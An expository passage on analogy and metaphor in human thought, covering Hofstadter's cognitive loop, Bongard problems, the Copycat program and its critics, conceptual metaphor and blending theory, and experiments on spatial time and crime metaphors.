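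Hofstadter illustrates the loop with a conversation, most of which took place. Two people walk past a church, and one notices what look like emergency sirens attached to the cross on the steeple. She sees this as trusting in God while keeping a backup, and the wartime phrase "praise the Lord and pass the ammunition" comes to mind. Then she remembers a hotel in Italy that stored her bags in its chapel. Unpacking this memory, she recalls a friend joking that the bags would be well protected there, and wonders why that should be a joke if a church is the house of God. That reminds her companion of churches whose roofs have collapsed on the congregation.

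By now they are talking about believers who act as though they doubted. The companion reverses the idea and thinks of the physicist Niels Bohr, a sceptic who supposedly hung a horseshoe over his door because he had heard that it worked even for people who didn't believe in it. Each step depends on how the speaker now sees the previous one. If the hotel memory had come up in a conversation about lost luggage, different details would have stood out and prompted a different memory.

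Hofstadter anticipates the complaint that he is merely repeating what philosophers have said for centuries, that one idea calls up another by association. He replies that the loop adds specific machinery, in which the mind transfers a packed memory into short-term memory and looks afresh at its contents. This is a fair reply, but he gives no rule for which of many possible memories will come up next, so the loop is easier to fit to a past conversation than to use for predicting a new one. His group's computer programs, including Copycat, make parts of the account more precise.

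### Thought without problems, and where goals come from

Psychologists have often treated analogy as a tool for solving problems. Hofstadter rejects this because he thinks everyday thought is nothing like problem-solving. He describes everyday thought as a nonrandom stroll through long-term memory. He acknowledges that the outside world constantly interrupts this stroll, so it fully determines the course of thought only when someone is alone and daydreaming or pondering.

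The conversation outside the church fits this description, since the two walkers aren't trying to achieve anything. His other examples fit less well. He was working on a problem, an anagram, when the pier came to mind, though the memory didn't help him solve it. Hofstadter and Sander describe a shopper who finds the sugar in an unfamiliar shop by thinking of where it is in other shops, and this analogy does solve a problem. It would be more accurate to say that people make analogies whether or not they have a problem to solve.

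Hofstadter uses biased perception to explain why thought so often seems to be heading somewhere. Over a lifetime, people acquire favourite concepts and try to see the world in terms of them. The woman outside the church, for example, sees hypocrisy again and again, and her thoughts keep returning to it though she never decided to pursue the subject. Sometimes a way of seeing a situation causes cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding ideas that clash, and the person looks for another way to see it. Hofstadter thinks that avoiding this discomfort steers the loop so strongly that thought becomes goal-driven.

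This may explain why people keep returning to certain themes and reinterpret awkward facts, but it explains much less about why they want things. A thirsty man wants water, and reinterpreting an empty glass won't relieve his thirst. His thirst may affect what he notices, so that a distant building looks like a café, but then the goal is biasing his perception, which is the reverse of Hofstadter's explanation. One could also describe avoiding dissonance as minimising discomfort, in the as-if sense of optimisation. Hofstadter doesn't, and he gives no measure of discomfort that would make the description exact.

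### The letter A and Bongard problems

Hofstadter and Sander print a page of capital As from advertising typefaces. No simple description, such as two strokes that lean towards each other with a bar between them, fits every A on the page. Readers still recognise them all, though some only within a word. Stating what the letters have in common would take many pages of quasi-legal language. Readers therefore perceive a form that can stay the same while every stroke changes. Hofstadter and Sander think the same is true of everyday concepts such as a chair or a mess.

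People search for such a form when they solve Bongard problems, the first hundred of which were devised by the Russian computer scientist Mikhail Bongard. Each problem has six drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to find what the drawings on the left share that those on the right lack. *Bongard Problems* (Hodges, 2026) presents two of them. In one of Bongard's own, the shapes on the left have roughly triangular outlines and those on the right have roughly four-sided ones. A solver who insisted on three perfectly straight sides would never find the answer.

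The other, by Hofstadter, is harder. The solver has to compare the curves with the straight lines in the same drawing. In the drawings on the left, the curves are longer than the straight lines, and in those on the right they are shorter. The same 6-centimetre curve, for example, would belong on the left beside a 2-centimetre line and on the right beside a 9-centimetre line. Listing what each drawing contains doesn't help, because both sides have straight lines and curves, and neither does looking at the sizes or positions of the curves alone.

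In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter sketched a program that would solve Bongard problems. As Hodges recounts, it would first label simple features such as curves and line segments, then look for relations between them, then for regularities among its own descriptions. It would treat every description as tentative, so comparing several drawings could change how it described each one. Hodges stresses that a description can be true and still useless for telling the two sides apart, and most of the work is in finding a useful one. Hofstadter's group later built a program for these problems called Phaeaco, which by the Center's account sometimes did well and sometimes failed badly.

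The two examples support the thesis in different ways. Nobody has a short rule for the letter A, so readers have to recognise it by resemblance. The answer to Hofstadter's Bongard problem is a short rule. A solver needs flexible perception to find that rule, but can then apply it with just a ruler.

### Does "analogy" now cover too much?

A vending machine accepts worn coins by measuring their diameter and weight and comparing these with stored values, allowing for small differences. This is inexact matching of something new to something old, but hardly anyone would say the machine makes analogies. Hofstadter could answer that he means matching between mental structures, which the machine doesn't have. But then inexactness can't be what makes a match an analogy, and the argument from ducks needs another premise.

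Psychologists who explain categorisation by overall similarity also accept that no two ducks are identical. They agree with Hofstadter that recognition is inexact, but deny that it is analogy. If "analogy" means inexact matching, they have no reason to disagree with him, but they learn nothing new. If it means matching by shared relations, as it does for Gentner, the claim is interesting, but the differences between ducks don't prove it.

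The best defence of this view is that no line can be drawn between categorising and analogy-making. Hofstadter and Sander compare three sentences. "The asparagus tips and the potato dumplings were delicious" sounds normal. If after-dinner witticisms replace the dumplings, the reader notices a slight stretch in the meaning of "delicious". If the look of surprise on Anna's face replaces them, the stretch is greater. Hofstadter and Sander conclude that a single mechanism underlies everything from plain categorising to inventive analogy.

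The examples do show a gradual change, but a gradual change can involve more than one mechanism. A person who speeds up steadily from a stroll to a sprint switches at some point from walking to running, which uses the legs differently. Quick judgements of overall similarity might mostly explain the dumplings example, while slower relational matching might mostly explain the example of Anna's face.

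People also seem able to apply some concepts without relying on resemblance. The number 91 looks prime because it is odd, ends in 1 like 31, 41, 61 and 71, and isn't in the multiplication tables that most people learn. But it is 7 × 13, as anyone who divides it by 7 will find. Hofstadter and Sander set prime numbers apart from everyday concepts, because one can state precisely what all primes share. They could still say that people learned division through analogies and recognise the digits by analogy. That may be so, but people settle whether 91 is prime by calculating, and judging by resemblance would give them the wrong answer.

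In *Surfaces and Essences*, a review of the book for *Times Higher Education*, the philosopher Martin Cohen (2013) criticises the same passage from the opposite direction. He asks how the definition of a prime could be precise if it has to be expressed in words, which are supposed to be endlessly blurry. He also complains that the book piles up examples without enough argument, and that it never explains what a concept is or how it relates to the things it covers. The last complaint is the most serious, because if a concept is a bundle of analogies, and an analogy matches a new thing to a concept, each is defined in terms of the other. Hofstadter and Sander can avoid this circularity by starting with a single remembered event, as their treatment of memories allows, but they would then need to explain how the first memories form before there are any concepts to describe them with.

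### Is analogy built from simpler abilities?

Another objection is that analogy is not basic, even though people make analogies all the time. Making one requires noticing resemblances and differences, directing attention and searching memory, so these abilities would be the real foundations. On this view, "A is to B as C is to D" is a format that people invented for laying out comparisons, originally between numbers, and later mistook for a mental process. Saying that someone understood a situation by analogy describes what they achieved without explaining how they did it. Scientists, for instance, often start with an image or a loose metaphor and work out the correspondences only afterwards.

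The puzzle "Washington is to Lincoln as 1 is to what?" has at least two answers. The answer is 16 if the relation is the order of the American presidents, and 5 if it is the value of the banknotes that carry their portraits. The format of the puzzle doesn't determine which relation to use, so something else has to. In experiments that the psychologist Johnson published in 1975, people completed deliberately senseless analogies such as "river is to story as milk is to what?", and independent judges found the great majority of their answers justifiable. If people can relate anything to anything, then the fact that they have related two things explains very little, and we still need to explain why they chose that relation over the others.

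Hofstadter's group has a good reply to part of this criticism. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition deliberately avoids the phrase "analogical reasoning" and uses "analogy" to mean only linking a present situation to something in memory. Hofstadter and Sander also dismiss the four-term format as a caricature, so criticism of that format does not apply to their view. They can also argue that a process may be central without being elementary. Muscle cells are simpler than the heart they make up, but a physiologist still has to refer to the heart to explain why blood circulates.

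The reply preserves the claim that analogy is important, but somewhat weakens the claim that it is the fundamental mechanism. If making an analogy just means noticing a resemblance, then the two sides agree about the foundations and differ over what to call them. People also need to notice differences. Hofstadter and Sander mention a diner who keeps track of which glass is hers during the meal, but ignores the distinction when she loads the dishwasher. An account of her behaviour has to explain why the difference matters during the meal and not afterwards, and calling both acts analogy doesn't explain that.

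### What would count against the thesis?

The claim that one mechanism does all of this is the part of the thesis that evidence could refute. There would be strong evidence against it if some people lost the ability to match situations by their relations but still recognised objects, words and familiar events normally, while others, with eyesight and hearing intact, lost that recognition but could still match relations. Neither pattern would be enough alone. Memory load already impairs relational matching while sparing matching by appearance, but Hofstadter could reply that a single mechanism fails first on its hardest tasks. That reply would not work if each ability could fail without the other.

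The loop also leads to a prediction about memory. If thought moves mainly through shared essences, remindings like the one that took Hofstadter back to the pier should be common, and most should depend more on shared relations than on shared people, places or words. His stories can't establish this. He remembers being reminded of the pier because it was so striking, and he has no record of the times when an equally good parallel in his memory failed to come to mind. To count those, an experimenter would have to give people one situation, wait, present a second with the same relations but different surface details, and see how many thought of the first without a hint. If hardly anyone did, even with situations as familiar as those of daily life, the central cognitive loop would be a poor description of how most thinking works.

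## How can a program build its description of a problem while solving it?

Hofstadter's account of thought depends on people seeing a situation in useful terms, but it doesn't specify how they arrive at those terms. Copycat, a program that Hofstadter conceived and Melanie Mitchell developed as his doctoral student, is an attempt to do so for one very small domain. Unlike the structure-mapping engine, which starts with two finished descriptions, Copycat starts with three strings of letters and almost no description of them, so it has to work out how to describe them while it looks for an answer.

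### Two puzzles about letters

If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Almost everyone answers ijl, because they see the change as replacing the rightmost letter with its successor, the next letter of the alphabet. In *The Copycat Project*, Hofstadter and Mitchell (1995) point out that other answers also fit the example. The rule might be to replace the rightmost letter with d, which gives ijd, or to replace every c with d, which leaves ijk unchanged. People seldom suggest these answers, and even those who suggest them find ijl more convincing.

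The puzzle is harder with xyz in place of ijk, because z has no successor. Many people go back to the start of the alphabet and answer xya. Copycat's designers deliberately ruled this out so that the solver would have to look at the strings differently. A literal rule still gives xyd. But the solver can also notice that abc begins at the start of the alphabet and xyz finishes at the end. If a therefore corresponds to z, then c corresponds to x, and xyz should be read from right to left. Its letters then go backwards through the alphabet, so the counterpart of moving c one step forwards is moving x one step backwards, which gives wyz.

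This answer depends on conceptual slippage, which means replacing one concept with a related one so that two situations can be matched. Here "first" slips to "last" and "successor" slips to "predecessor". *Copycat* (Mitchell, 1990) gives the everyday example of someone asked to name the First Lady of Great Britain when Margaret Thatcher was prime minister. They might have chosen her husband Denis, letting "president" slip to "prime minister" and "wife" to "husband".

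Hofstadter and Mitchell think that people let a concept slip only under pressure from the situation. One puzzle asks what ijkk should change to if aabc changes to aabd. Changing only the last letter gives ijkl, which seems crude because it splits the two ks. Most people prefer ijll, in which "letter" has slipped to "group of letters". People who also try to account for the doubled a usually match aa with kk, read ijkk backwards and answer hjkk. The equivalent answer to the original puzzle, hjk, would be bizarre, because nothing about ijk suggests reading it backwards.

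The designers meant these puzzles to represent analogies in general, with "successor" standing for any relation between different things, such as "parent of" or "employed by". They left out the sounds and shapes of letters, any words the letters might spell, and arithmetical facts, such as t being eleven places after i.

### Concepts whose distances change

Copycat keeps about 60 concepts in a network called the Slipnet. They include the 26 letters, "successor", "leftmost", "group" and "opposite". Links join related concepts, and the shorter a link is, the more easily one concept can slip to the other.

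The lengths of the links change during a run. Each concept has a level of activation, which rises when the program finds an instance of it in the strings and then decays. Some concepts also label links. "Opposite", for example, labels the links between "left" and "right" and between "successor" and "predecessor". When "opposite" becomes active, all the links it labels shorten, so one reversal makes others more likely. In the ijk puzzle nothing activates "opposite", so "successor" and "predecessor" stay far apart.

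Each concept also has a fixed conceptual depth, a number meant to reflect how far the concept is from what one can see directly. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter a. Deep concepts lose activation slowly and resist slipping, so once the program has found one, it tends to influence the rest of the run. This ranking differs from Gentner's, in which relations are always more abstract than attributes. Copycat treats being the first letter of the alphabet, an attribute, as deeper than the relation "successor", because Hofstadter and Mitchell consider it harder to perceive.

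### Building and destroying structures

Copycat uses the Workspace to build its description of the strings. At first, the description contains only each letter's type, which letters are next to it, and labels for the leftmost and rightmost letters. Copycat gradually adds bonds between neighbouring letters, groups of bonded letters, and bridges between items in different strings that it treats as counterparts. Each bridge records the slippages it requires. In the ijkk puzzle, a bridge from aa to kk relies on both being pairs of identical letters, and it requires "leftmost" to slip to "rightmost".

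Small pieces of code called codelets build all the structures that make up the description. For the string mrrjjj, one codelet might propose a bond between the two rs, another might estimate how well the bond would fit with existing ones, and a third might build it. The process can stop at any stage if the structure looks unpromising. Other codelets destroy structures, and incompatible structures compete for a place in the Workspace.

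Codelets wait in a pool called the Coderack. Each has an urgency, and the program chooses the next one to run by a lottery weighted by urgency. Suppose the pool contains 90 codelets with urgency 1 and one with urgency 10. The urgencies total 100, so the lottery has a 90% chance of choosing one of the 90. A program that always ran the most urgent codelet would choose the one with urgency 10 every time, and if new urgent codelets kept arriving, it might never run the others. Hofstadter and Mitchell use the lottery so that many weak reasons for exploring something can outweigh one strong reason for exploring something else.

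Copycat explores possibilities through a "parallel terraced scan". It makes quick checks on many possibilities and slower ones on the few that pass. Codelets working on different possibilities take turns, so several lines of exploration advance together, and the promising ones advance faster. Copycat's findings also change what it looks for next. When it finds a successor bond in abc, "successor" becomes active in the Slipnet, which adds codelets that look for successor bonds elsewhere.

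### Temperature

A number called the temperature measures how little coherent structure the program has built. It starts at 100, falls as strong and compatible structures accumulate, and rises when they break. It also controls how random the program's decisions are. If one object deserves twice as much attention as another, a codelet is twice as likely to choose it at a medium temperature. At a very high temperature the two have nearly equal chances, and at a very low one the codelet almost always chooses the more deserving object. The program therefore explores widely early in a run, when it has little information, and becomes more selective later.

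In *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, Mitchell and Hofstadter defend this policy by comparing it to a gambling problem. A gambler with a two-armed slot machine doesn't know which arm pays better. According to a mathematical result from John Holland, the best strategy is to keep trying both arms but favour the apparently better one more and more strongly as evidence accumulates. This supports the general idea of exploring widely at first and narrowing down later, but it doesn't show that Copycat's policy is optimal. The gambler receives actual payoffs from arms whose odds stay the same, whereas a codelet only estimates a structure's promise, and a structure's promise depends on what else the program has built.

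### From ijk to ijl, and from xyz to wyz or xyd

Copycat needs no slippage to reach ijl. It groups abc and ijk as left-to-right runs of successors, and builds bridges from a to i, b to j and c to k. It describes the change from abc to abd by the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". The concepts "rightmost" and "successor" each correspond to themselves, so the rule applies to ijk unchanged.

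Mitchell and Hofstadter published a run on xyz that starts in the same way and ends in wyz.

| What happens in the Workspace | Temperature |
|---|---|
| The strings have no structure yet | 100 |
| Copycat builds some bonds, and a bridge from c to z as rightmost letters | 76 |
| It adds more bonds between successive letters | 71 |
| It groups abc and xyz as successors going to the right, with bridges a–x, b–y and c–z | Almost 0 |
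| It cannot find a successor of z, and the a–x bridge breaks | 100 |
| It builds a bridge from a to z and begins to regroup xyz from right to left | 60 |
| It completes the new grouping and the remaining bridges | Low |

The failure raises the temperature and, because z caused it, makes the concept Z highly active. Z passes activation to "last letter of the alphabet", which passes some to "first letter of the alphabet". These concepts, which had played no part until then, make it possible to match a with z. The high temperature makes it easier to remove the structures that prevent this match.

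The bridge from a to z requires two slippages, "leftmost" to "rightmost" and "first" to "last". It also puts pressure on the program to reverse its reading of the rest of xyz. "Right" then slips to "left", "successor" to "predecessor" and "successor group" to "predecessor group". Because c now corresponds to x, "rightmost" slips to "leftmost". The middle letters correspond without a slippage. Applying the slippages to the original rule gives "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", so the answer is wyz.

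In a run that ends in xyd, the program describes the change from c to d differently. Its rule is "replace the rightmost letter by D", which doesn't require a successor of z. The program may start with this literal description or switch to it later, but it doesn't need to see xyz in a new way. The bridges can remain a–x, b–y and c–z, with no slippage. The answer yyz comes from a partial reversal, in which "rightmost" slips to "leftmost" but "successor" stays the same, so x becomes y.

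The wyz run also shows a limit of temperature as a measure. The temperature fell almost to zero just before the program discovered that it couldn't produce an answer. Temperature measures how well the structures fit one another, and structures can fit together perfectly without leading to an answer.

### Obvious answers and deep ones

Mitchell and Hofstadter acknowledge that the version of Copycat they describe rarely answered wyz. It more often produced xyd, yyz, or xyz unchanged, and on most runs it either never built the bridge from a to z or soon destroyed it. *Competing Models of Analogy* (Burns and Holyoak, 1994) summarises Mitchell's later results, in which xyd was the most common answer and wyz the second most common. People who were not allowed to answer xya gave wyz most often, but also gave a wide range of other answers.

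Copycat matched people better on another puzzle, in which the string to change is kji. Its most common answers over a thousand runs were kjh, kjj and lji, which were also the most common among college students. This is good evidence that the program finds the same kinds of answer as people, though the students also gave many others. The xyz results, though, suggest that people switch to reading the string in reverse more readily than Copycat does once the obvious answer is blocked.

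Hofstadter and Mitchell realised only after building the program that the temperature at the end of a run could serve as a rough rating of the answer, with lower temperatures indicating better answers. Frequency and final temperature measure different things. An answer is frequent if many paths lead to it, and it has a low final temperature if strong, coherent structures support it. An obvious answer such as ijl can be frequent and also have a low final temperature. A deep answer such as wyz can be rare, because it depends on an unlikely bridge surviving, and still end with a low temperature, because many slippages then support one another.

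However, the rating isn't independent evidence that wyz is a good answer. The designers chose the depth of each concept, which affects how strong a structure is. They say they gave high depth values to concepts that kept turning up in what they considered the best insights. A low temperature for an insightful answer therefore partly reflects their own view of insight.

### Copycat and simulated annealing

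Copycat's temperature resembles one in simulated annealing, an optimisation method named after the slow cooling of metal. In its usual form, an annealing program makes a random change to its current solution and always keeps the change if it lowers the cost. If the change raises the cost by an amount Δ, the program keeps it with probability

P = e^(−Δ/T),

where T is the temperature. A change that adds 2 to the cost has a 37% chance of acceptance when T is 2, but only about a 2% chance when T is 0.5. At high temperatures the program can therefore leave a mediocre solution by passing through worse ones, and as it cools, it settles down.

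In standard annealing, a schedule fixed in advance lowers the temperature T step by step. Copycat instead calculates its temperature from the structures in the Workspace. The temperature often rises and falls several times in a run, as it did when the program failed to find a successor of z. Under a fixed schedule, the temperature might already have been low by then, and the program would have had little chance of breaking up its first view of xyz.

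In *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) call Copycat's method a form of simulated annealing, while acknowledging that its temperature depends partly on the current solution. The label is reasonable for the way randomness decreases, but Copycat also differs from annealing in how it judges its structures. Annealing normally minimises a fixed function, whereas Copycat's standard changes with its view of the problem, because the strength of a bond depends partly on which concepts are active.

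### The dispute over ready-made descriptions

In a 1992 paper, David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter used Copycat to argue against programs such as the structure-mapping engine. They objected that the people who write these programs' inputs have already done the hard part of making an analogy, which is selecting the relevant facts and putting them in a convenient form. They also argued that a separate program couldn't supply the descriptions. Perception can't be separated from the rest of cognition even in principle, they said, because how someone should describe a situation depends on what they are comparing it with. Copycat, for example, reads xyz from left to right or from right to left depending on how the match with abc is going.

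Hofstadter makes a similar case against ACME, Holyoak and Thagard's program, in which possible correspondences compete in a network. Suppose ACME receives two pairs of statements about the approach to war:

- PRESIDENT OF(Saddam, Iraq) and INVADE(Iraq, Kuwait)
- FÜHRER OF(Hitler, Germany) and OCCUPY(Germany, Austria)

ACME can match Saddam with Hitler because Iraq and Germany each appear twice, in the same positions. But GREATER THAN(5, 2) and TWICE(2, 1) have the same pattern, so on form alone Saddam could just as well correspond to the number 5. ACME also uses similarity of meaning, but a person has to specify which terms are similar. Adding facts, such as that Kuwait didn't want to be invaded, could rule out bad analogies. Hofstadter argues that choosing these facts requires an understanding of what matters in the situation, which the program lacks.

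Burns and Holyoak tested ACME on Copycat's puzzles. They gave it the letters, their positions and the successor and predecessor relations, using only concepts that Copycat also has. For the kji puzzle, this produced a network of 421 units, including possible correspondences, joined by 4,463 links. Without further help, ACME answered kjh, the most common answer from both Copycat and people. It also produced some answers that people give but that nobody had reported from Copycat, such as kjl.

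Burns and Holyoak had to intervene to get other common answers. On xyz, ACME first answered zyw. It answered wyz only after they set it to favour matching the start of one string with the end of the other. To get xyd, they replaced the information about successors and predecessors with simpler definitions of the letters. They argue that favouring a match doesn't give the network the answer, because it still has to work out the rest, and that a future version could vary such preferences at random. Both points are fair, but matching the start with the end is the insight that Copycat had to find for itself after its first attempt failed. The experiment shows that ACME can work out the consequences of a new way of seeing the strings, but not how a program could find one.

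Forbus and colleagues have a stronger reply to the claim that perception and mapping are inseparable. They argue that two processes can take turns and influence each other without being a single process. The heart and lungs, for example, depend on each other constantly, yet physiologists have learned a great deal by studying the circulatory and respiratory systems separately. They add that Mitchell's own analysis of Copycat distinguishes the parts that build descriptions from the parts that compare them.

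Forbus and colleagues discuss an experiment on drawings of creatures with hand-like shapes. People who compared an ambiguous creature with a three-pronged one said that both had three prongs, while people who compared it with a four-pronged one said that both had four. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter could take this as support for their view, since the comparison changed the description. Forbus and colleagues explain it by a cycle in which a rough description leads to a first match, and the match guides a second look that fills in the details. They also note that this flexibility has limits, since nobody can see the three-pronged creature as having six prongs.

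Their best evidence is Phineas, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that uses the structure-mapping engine as one component. In one test, Phineas was given a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick is put in cold water, but no theory of heat flow. It searched its stored examples for similar behaviour and found one in which a flow of liquid made two pressures equal. It then proposed a new process with temperature in place of pressure, but the process still needed a path for the heat to flow through. Phineas inferred one from background knowledge that a liquid path is a kind of connection and that an object in water is in contact with the water. It then ran a simulation to check whether the new theory explained the original observations.

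Phineas therefore built part of its description during the analogy, although its mapping component was separate. This refutes the claim that a program designed this way can't do so, but it doesn't show that the design works in general. Phineas's designers gave it a vocabulary for physical processes, and Forbus and colleagues concede that its method of finding stored examples is the least psychologically plausible part of the program.

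They also object that Copycat itself relies on hand-coding. Its designers chose the concepts in the Slipnet, the links along which they can slip and each concept's depth. The input also identifies each letter, so the program doesn't have to recognise them. This is true, but it only partly answers the original complaint. Copycat's designers provide the same concepts for every puzzle, and the program decides during each run how to apply them to the strings. Someone who writes an input for the structure-mapping engine by hand makes many of those decisions for the particular case. This difference largely disappears when another program writes the input.

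Chalmers, French and Hofstadter were right that a theory of mapping leaves out much of what makes an analogy difficult, but Forbus and colleagues showed that this is no reason to abandon separate components. Neither side had a program that could acquire its basic concepts from experience. Copycat's Slipnet returns to its original state after every run, so finding wyz once doesn't help the program find it again. Copycat also stores no past episodes, so a new puzzle can't remind it of an earlier one in the way Hofstadter was reminded of the pier. It models how concepts it already has come to fit a new situation, using about 60 concepts and a few short strings.

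## Does metaphor shape thought, or only the way people talk?

Copycat's designers supplied its concepts, so the program can't show where concepts come from. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson proposed an answer for human concepts. They argued that people understand abstract things such as love and time largely in terms of bodily experiences such as moving and holding. On this view, a couple who say their marriage has hit a dead end both think and talk about it as a journey.

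### Love as a journey, time as space

Lakoff and Johnson call such a link a conceptual metaphor, meaning a standing mapping from one domain of experience to another. Journeys map onto love as follows:

- the travellers correspond to the lovers
- the vehicle corresponds to the relationship
- the destination corresponds to what the couple want from life
- obstacles on the road correspond to difficulties
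- a crossroads corresponds to a decision about whether to stay together

The mapping also carries inferences. Travellers whose car is stuck can try to get it moving, abandon it, or stay in it and go nowhere. A couple in difficulty can likewise work on the relationship, leave it, or stay in it without hope of improvement.

Like structure-mapping, this involves correspondences and candidate inferences, but a conceptual metaphor is supposed to be in memory already. That would explain why listeners immediately understand a new expression such as "our marriage is in the slow lane". The mapping also mostly goes one way, since people seldom describe a motorway in terms of love.

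English has two spatial metaphors for time, which Gentner, Imai and Boroditsky call ego-moving and time-moving in *As time goes by* (2002).

| Space | Ego-moving: "we are approaching the holidays" | Time-moving: "the holidays are approaching" |
|---|---|---|
| The observer | A person moving towards the future | A person standing still |
| Objects on the path | Events that stay where they are | Events that move towards the person |
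| What lies ahead | The future | The future |
| What lies behind | The past | The past |
| Moving something forward | Making it later | Making it earlier |

The last row makes some English sentences ambiguous. For example, "Wednesday's meeting has been moved forward two days" can mean that the meeting is now on Friday or on Monday.

### Patterns from the body

Lakoff and Johnson trace these mappings to image schemas, simple patterns that recur in bodily experience. The container schema has an inside, a boundary and an outside. Anyone who has handled cups and boxes knows that if a ball is in a cup and the cup is in a box, the ball is in the box. Reasoning about categories follows the same pattern, so if spaniels are dogs and dogs are animals, spaniels are animals. The path schema has a start, a goal and points between them, and people apply it when they say they are halfway through a degree.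 The balance schema comes from standing upright and carrying loads, and people apply it when they weigh the arguments on each side.

The claim is that these patterns give abstract thought its form. The spaniel example shows that two kinds of reasoning have the same form, but it doesn't show that people got one from the other. Spatial metaphors for time also differ between languages. In Mandarin, last month is the "up" month and next month is the "down" month. Boroditsky and colleagues (2011) cite a corpus of written Mandarin in which 36% of the spatial metaphors for time were vertical, whereas such metaphors are rare in English. Speakers of both languages have the same kind of body, so something besides bodily experience, such as convention, must help determine which spatial pattern they use for time.

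### Blending two situations

Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner thought a mapping from one domain to another was too simple to explain many ideas. They illustrated their alternative, conceptual blending, with a riddle. A monk sets off up a mountain path at dawn and reaches the top at sunset. Some days later, he sets off down the same path at dawn and reaches the foot at sunset. Is there a place on the path that he passes at the same time of day on both journeys?

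There must be, and the easiest way to see it is to imagine both journeys happening on the same day. One monk is walking up while another is walking down, so they have to meet. In Fauconnier and Turner's terms, the solver sets up four mental spaces, which are small, temporary bundles of information:

1. One input space contains the climb.
2. The other input space contains the descent.
3. A generic space contains what the two have in common, namely a man, a path and a day's walk.
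4. The blended space merges the two days into one and the two paths into one, but keeps the monks separate.

The solver then lets the imagined day run until the monks meet. The meeting isn't in either input, since the real monk never met himself. Fauconnier and Turner call this emergent structure. It is the main difference from a one-way mapping, which carries what is already in the source to the target. It may also explain insults such as "that surgeon is a butcher". Butchers are usually good at their job, so a mapping from butchery has no incompetence to carry over. The incompetence appears only when someone imagines using a butcher's methods for a surgeon's purpose.

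Blending theory describes such cases well, but it is hard to test. The psychologist Raymond Gibbs objected in 2000 that it is a framework with no central hypothesis an experiment could refute. David Ritchie argued that simpler processes could explain many of the proposed blends. In the riddle, for example, a solver has to imagine two monks on one path, but nothing in the solution shows that the solver also set up a generic space.

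### Is the language good evidence?

Lakoff and Johnson's evidence came mainly from the way people talk. The psychologist Gregory Murphy objected in a 1996 paper, *On Metaphoric Representation*, that this reasoning is circular. If the only evidence that people think of love as a journey is that they use travel words for it, then that way of thinking can't also be used to explain the words. Speakers may have inherited the expressions, or they may have noticed that love and journeys are alike in some ways while understanding each separately.

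Murphy distinguished a strong claim from a weak one. On the strong claim, an abstract concept gets most of its structure from the metaphor. But people who speak of attacking and defending positions in an argument don't expect anyone to be physically injured. Defenders of the theory say that the mapping is only partial. To know which parts of war to leave out, however, people must already know something about arguments that they didn't get from war. The weak claim is that people have a separate concept of argument, which the metaphor can influence. Murphy's objection is much weaker against this claim, but the claim still needs evidence other than the metaphors themselves.

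### Priming time with space

Boroditsky (2000), in *Metaphoric structuring*, looked for such evidence in three experiments. In one, people answered questions about pictures of either a person moving past objects or objects moving along. They then read that next Wednesday's meeting had been moved forward two days, and said which day it was now on. People who had thought about a moving person tended to say Friday, and people who had thought about moving objects tended to say Monday, as the two mappings predict. Another experiment found that thinking about space affected judgements about time, but thinking about time did not affect judgements about space.

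These results are better evidence than a list of expressions, because Boroditsky changed how people were thinking about space and observed the effect on an answer about time. But the answer depended on the word "forward", and the pictures may only have influenced how people interpreted it. Later experiments avoided this problem by asking people to judge how long a line stayed on a screen. Longer lines seemed to last longer, but a line's duration had no such effect on judgements of its length. This shows that the influence isn't confined to language, though it involves only quantity and not all the correspondences in the table.

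Boroditsky proposed that with frequent use, people come to store the mapping between space and time as part of what they know about time, so they no longer need to consult space to think about it. This is a weaker view than the one Murphy attacked, because it makes space a source of the concept of time and only an occasional influence on it.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Time is a special case, because nearly everyone talks about it in spatial terms. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) tested whether a metaphor could affect opinions on public policy. They first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal beast or virus in a city. People wanted to hunt the beast and cage or kill it, but to find the source of the virus and prevent its spread. In the main experiments, participants read a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison, which described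 the crime as a beast for half of them and as a virus for the other half. If the metaphor guided their reasoning, readers of the beast version should favour enforcement, such as more police and prisons, over social reform more often than readers of the virus version.

| Experiment | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Metaphor in several phrases; 485 students proposed solutions | 74% | 56% |
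| 2. Metaphor in one word only | 71% | 54% |
| 3. No metaphor; people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading | 64% | 65% |
| 4. One-word metaphor at the start; people chose which of four areas to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| 5. As in experiment 4, but with the metaphor at the end | 31% | 36% |

Experiment 3 suggests that having beasts or viruses in mind is not enough. Thibodeau and Boroditsky explain the last two experiments by arguing that an early metaphor affects how people read what follows. The crime report goes on to say, for example, that the city's "defense systems have weakened", which could suggest a broken fence or a failing immune system. Very few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them. In experiment 1, only 3% picked it as the most influential part of the report, and most of the others chose the crime figures, which were the same in both versions.

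Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated the study four times, once in Dutch and three times in English, and found no effect of the metaphor. They asked people to rank five policies that Thibodeau and Boroditsky had used in 2013. They also added a version that called crime "a problem", and versions without the later phrases that could fit a beast or a virus. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, 53% of those who read about a beast ranked an enforcement policy first, as did 55% of those who read about a virus and 56% of those who read about a problem. In two of the experiments, they also measured opinions before the reading, and found that people moved towards enforcement afterwards, whichever version they read.

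Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the result depended on how one classified a single policy, setting up neighbourhood watch programmes and doing more community outreach. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, its average rating had fallen from 59 in 2011 to 37 by 2014. They therefore reclassified it as reform, and combined the relevant part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own. Enforcement was now the first choice of 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group. Under the old classification, the difference in the combined results had been in the opposite direction.

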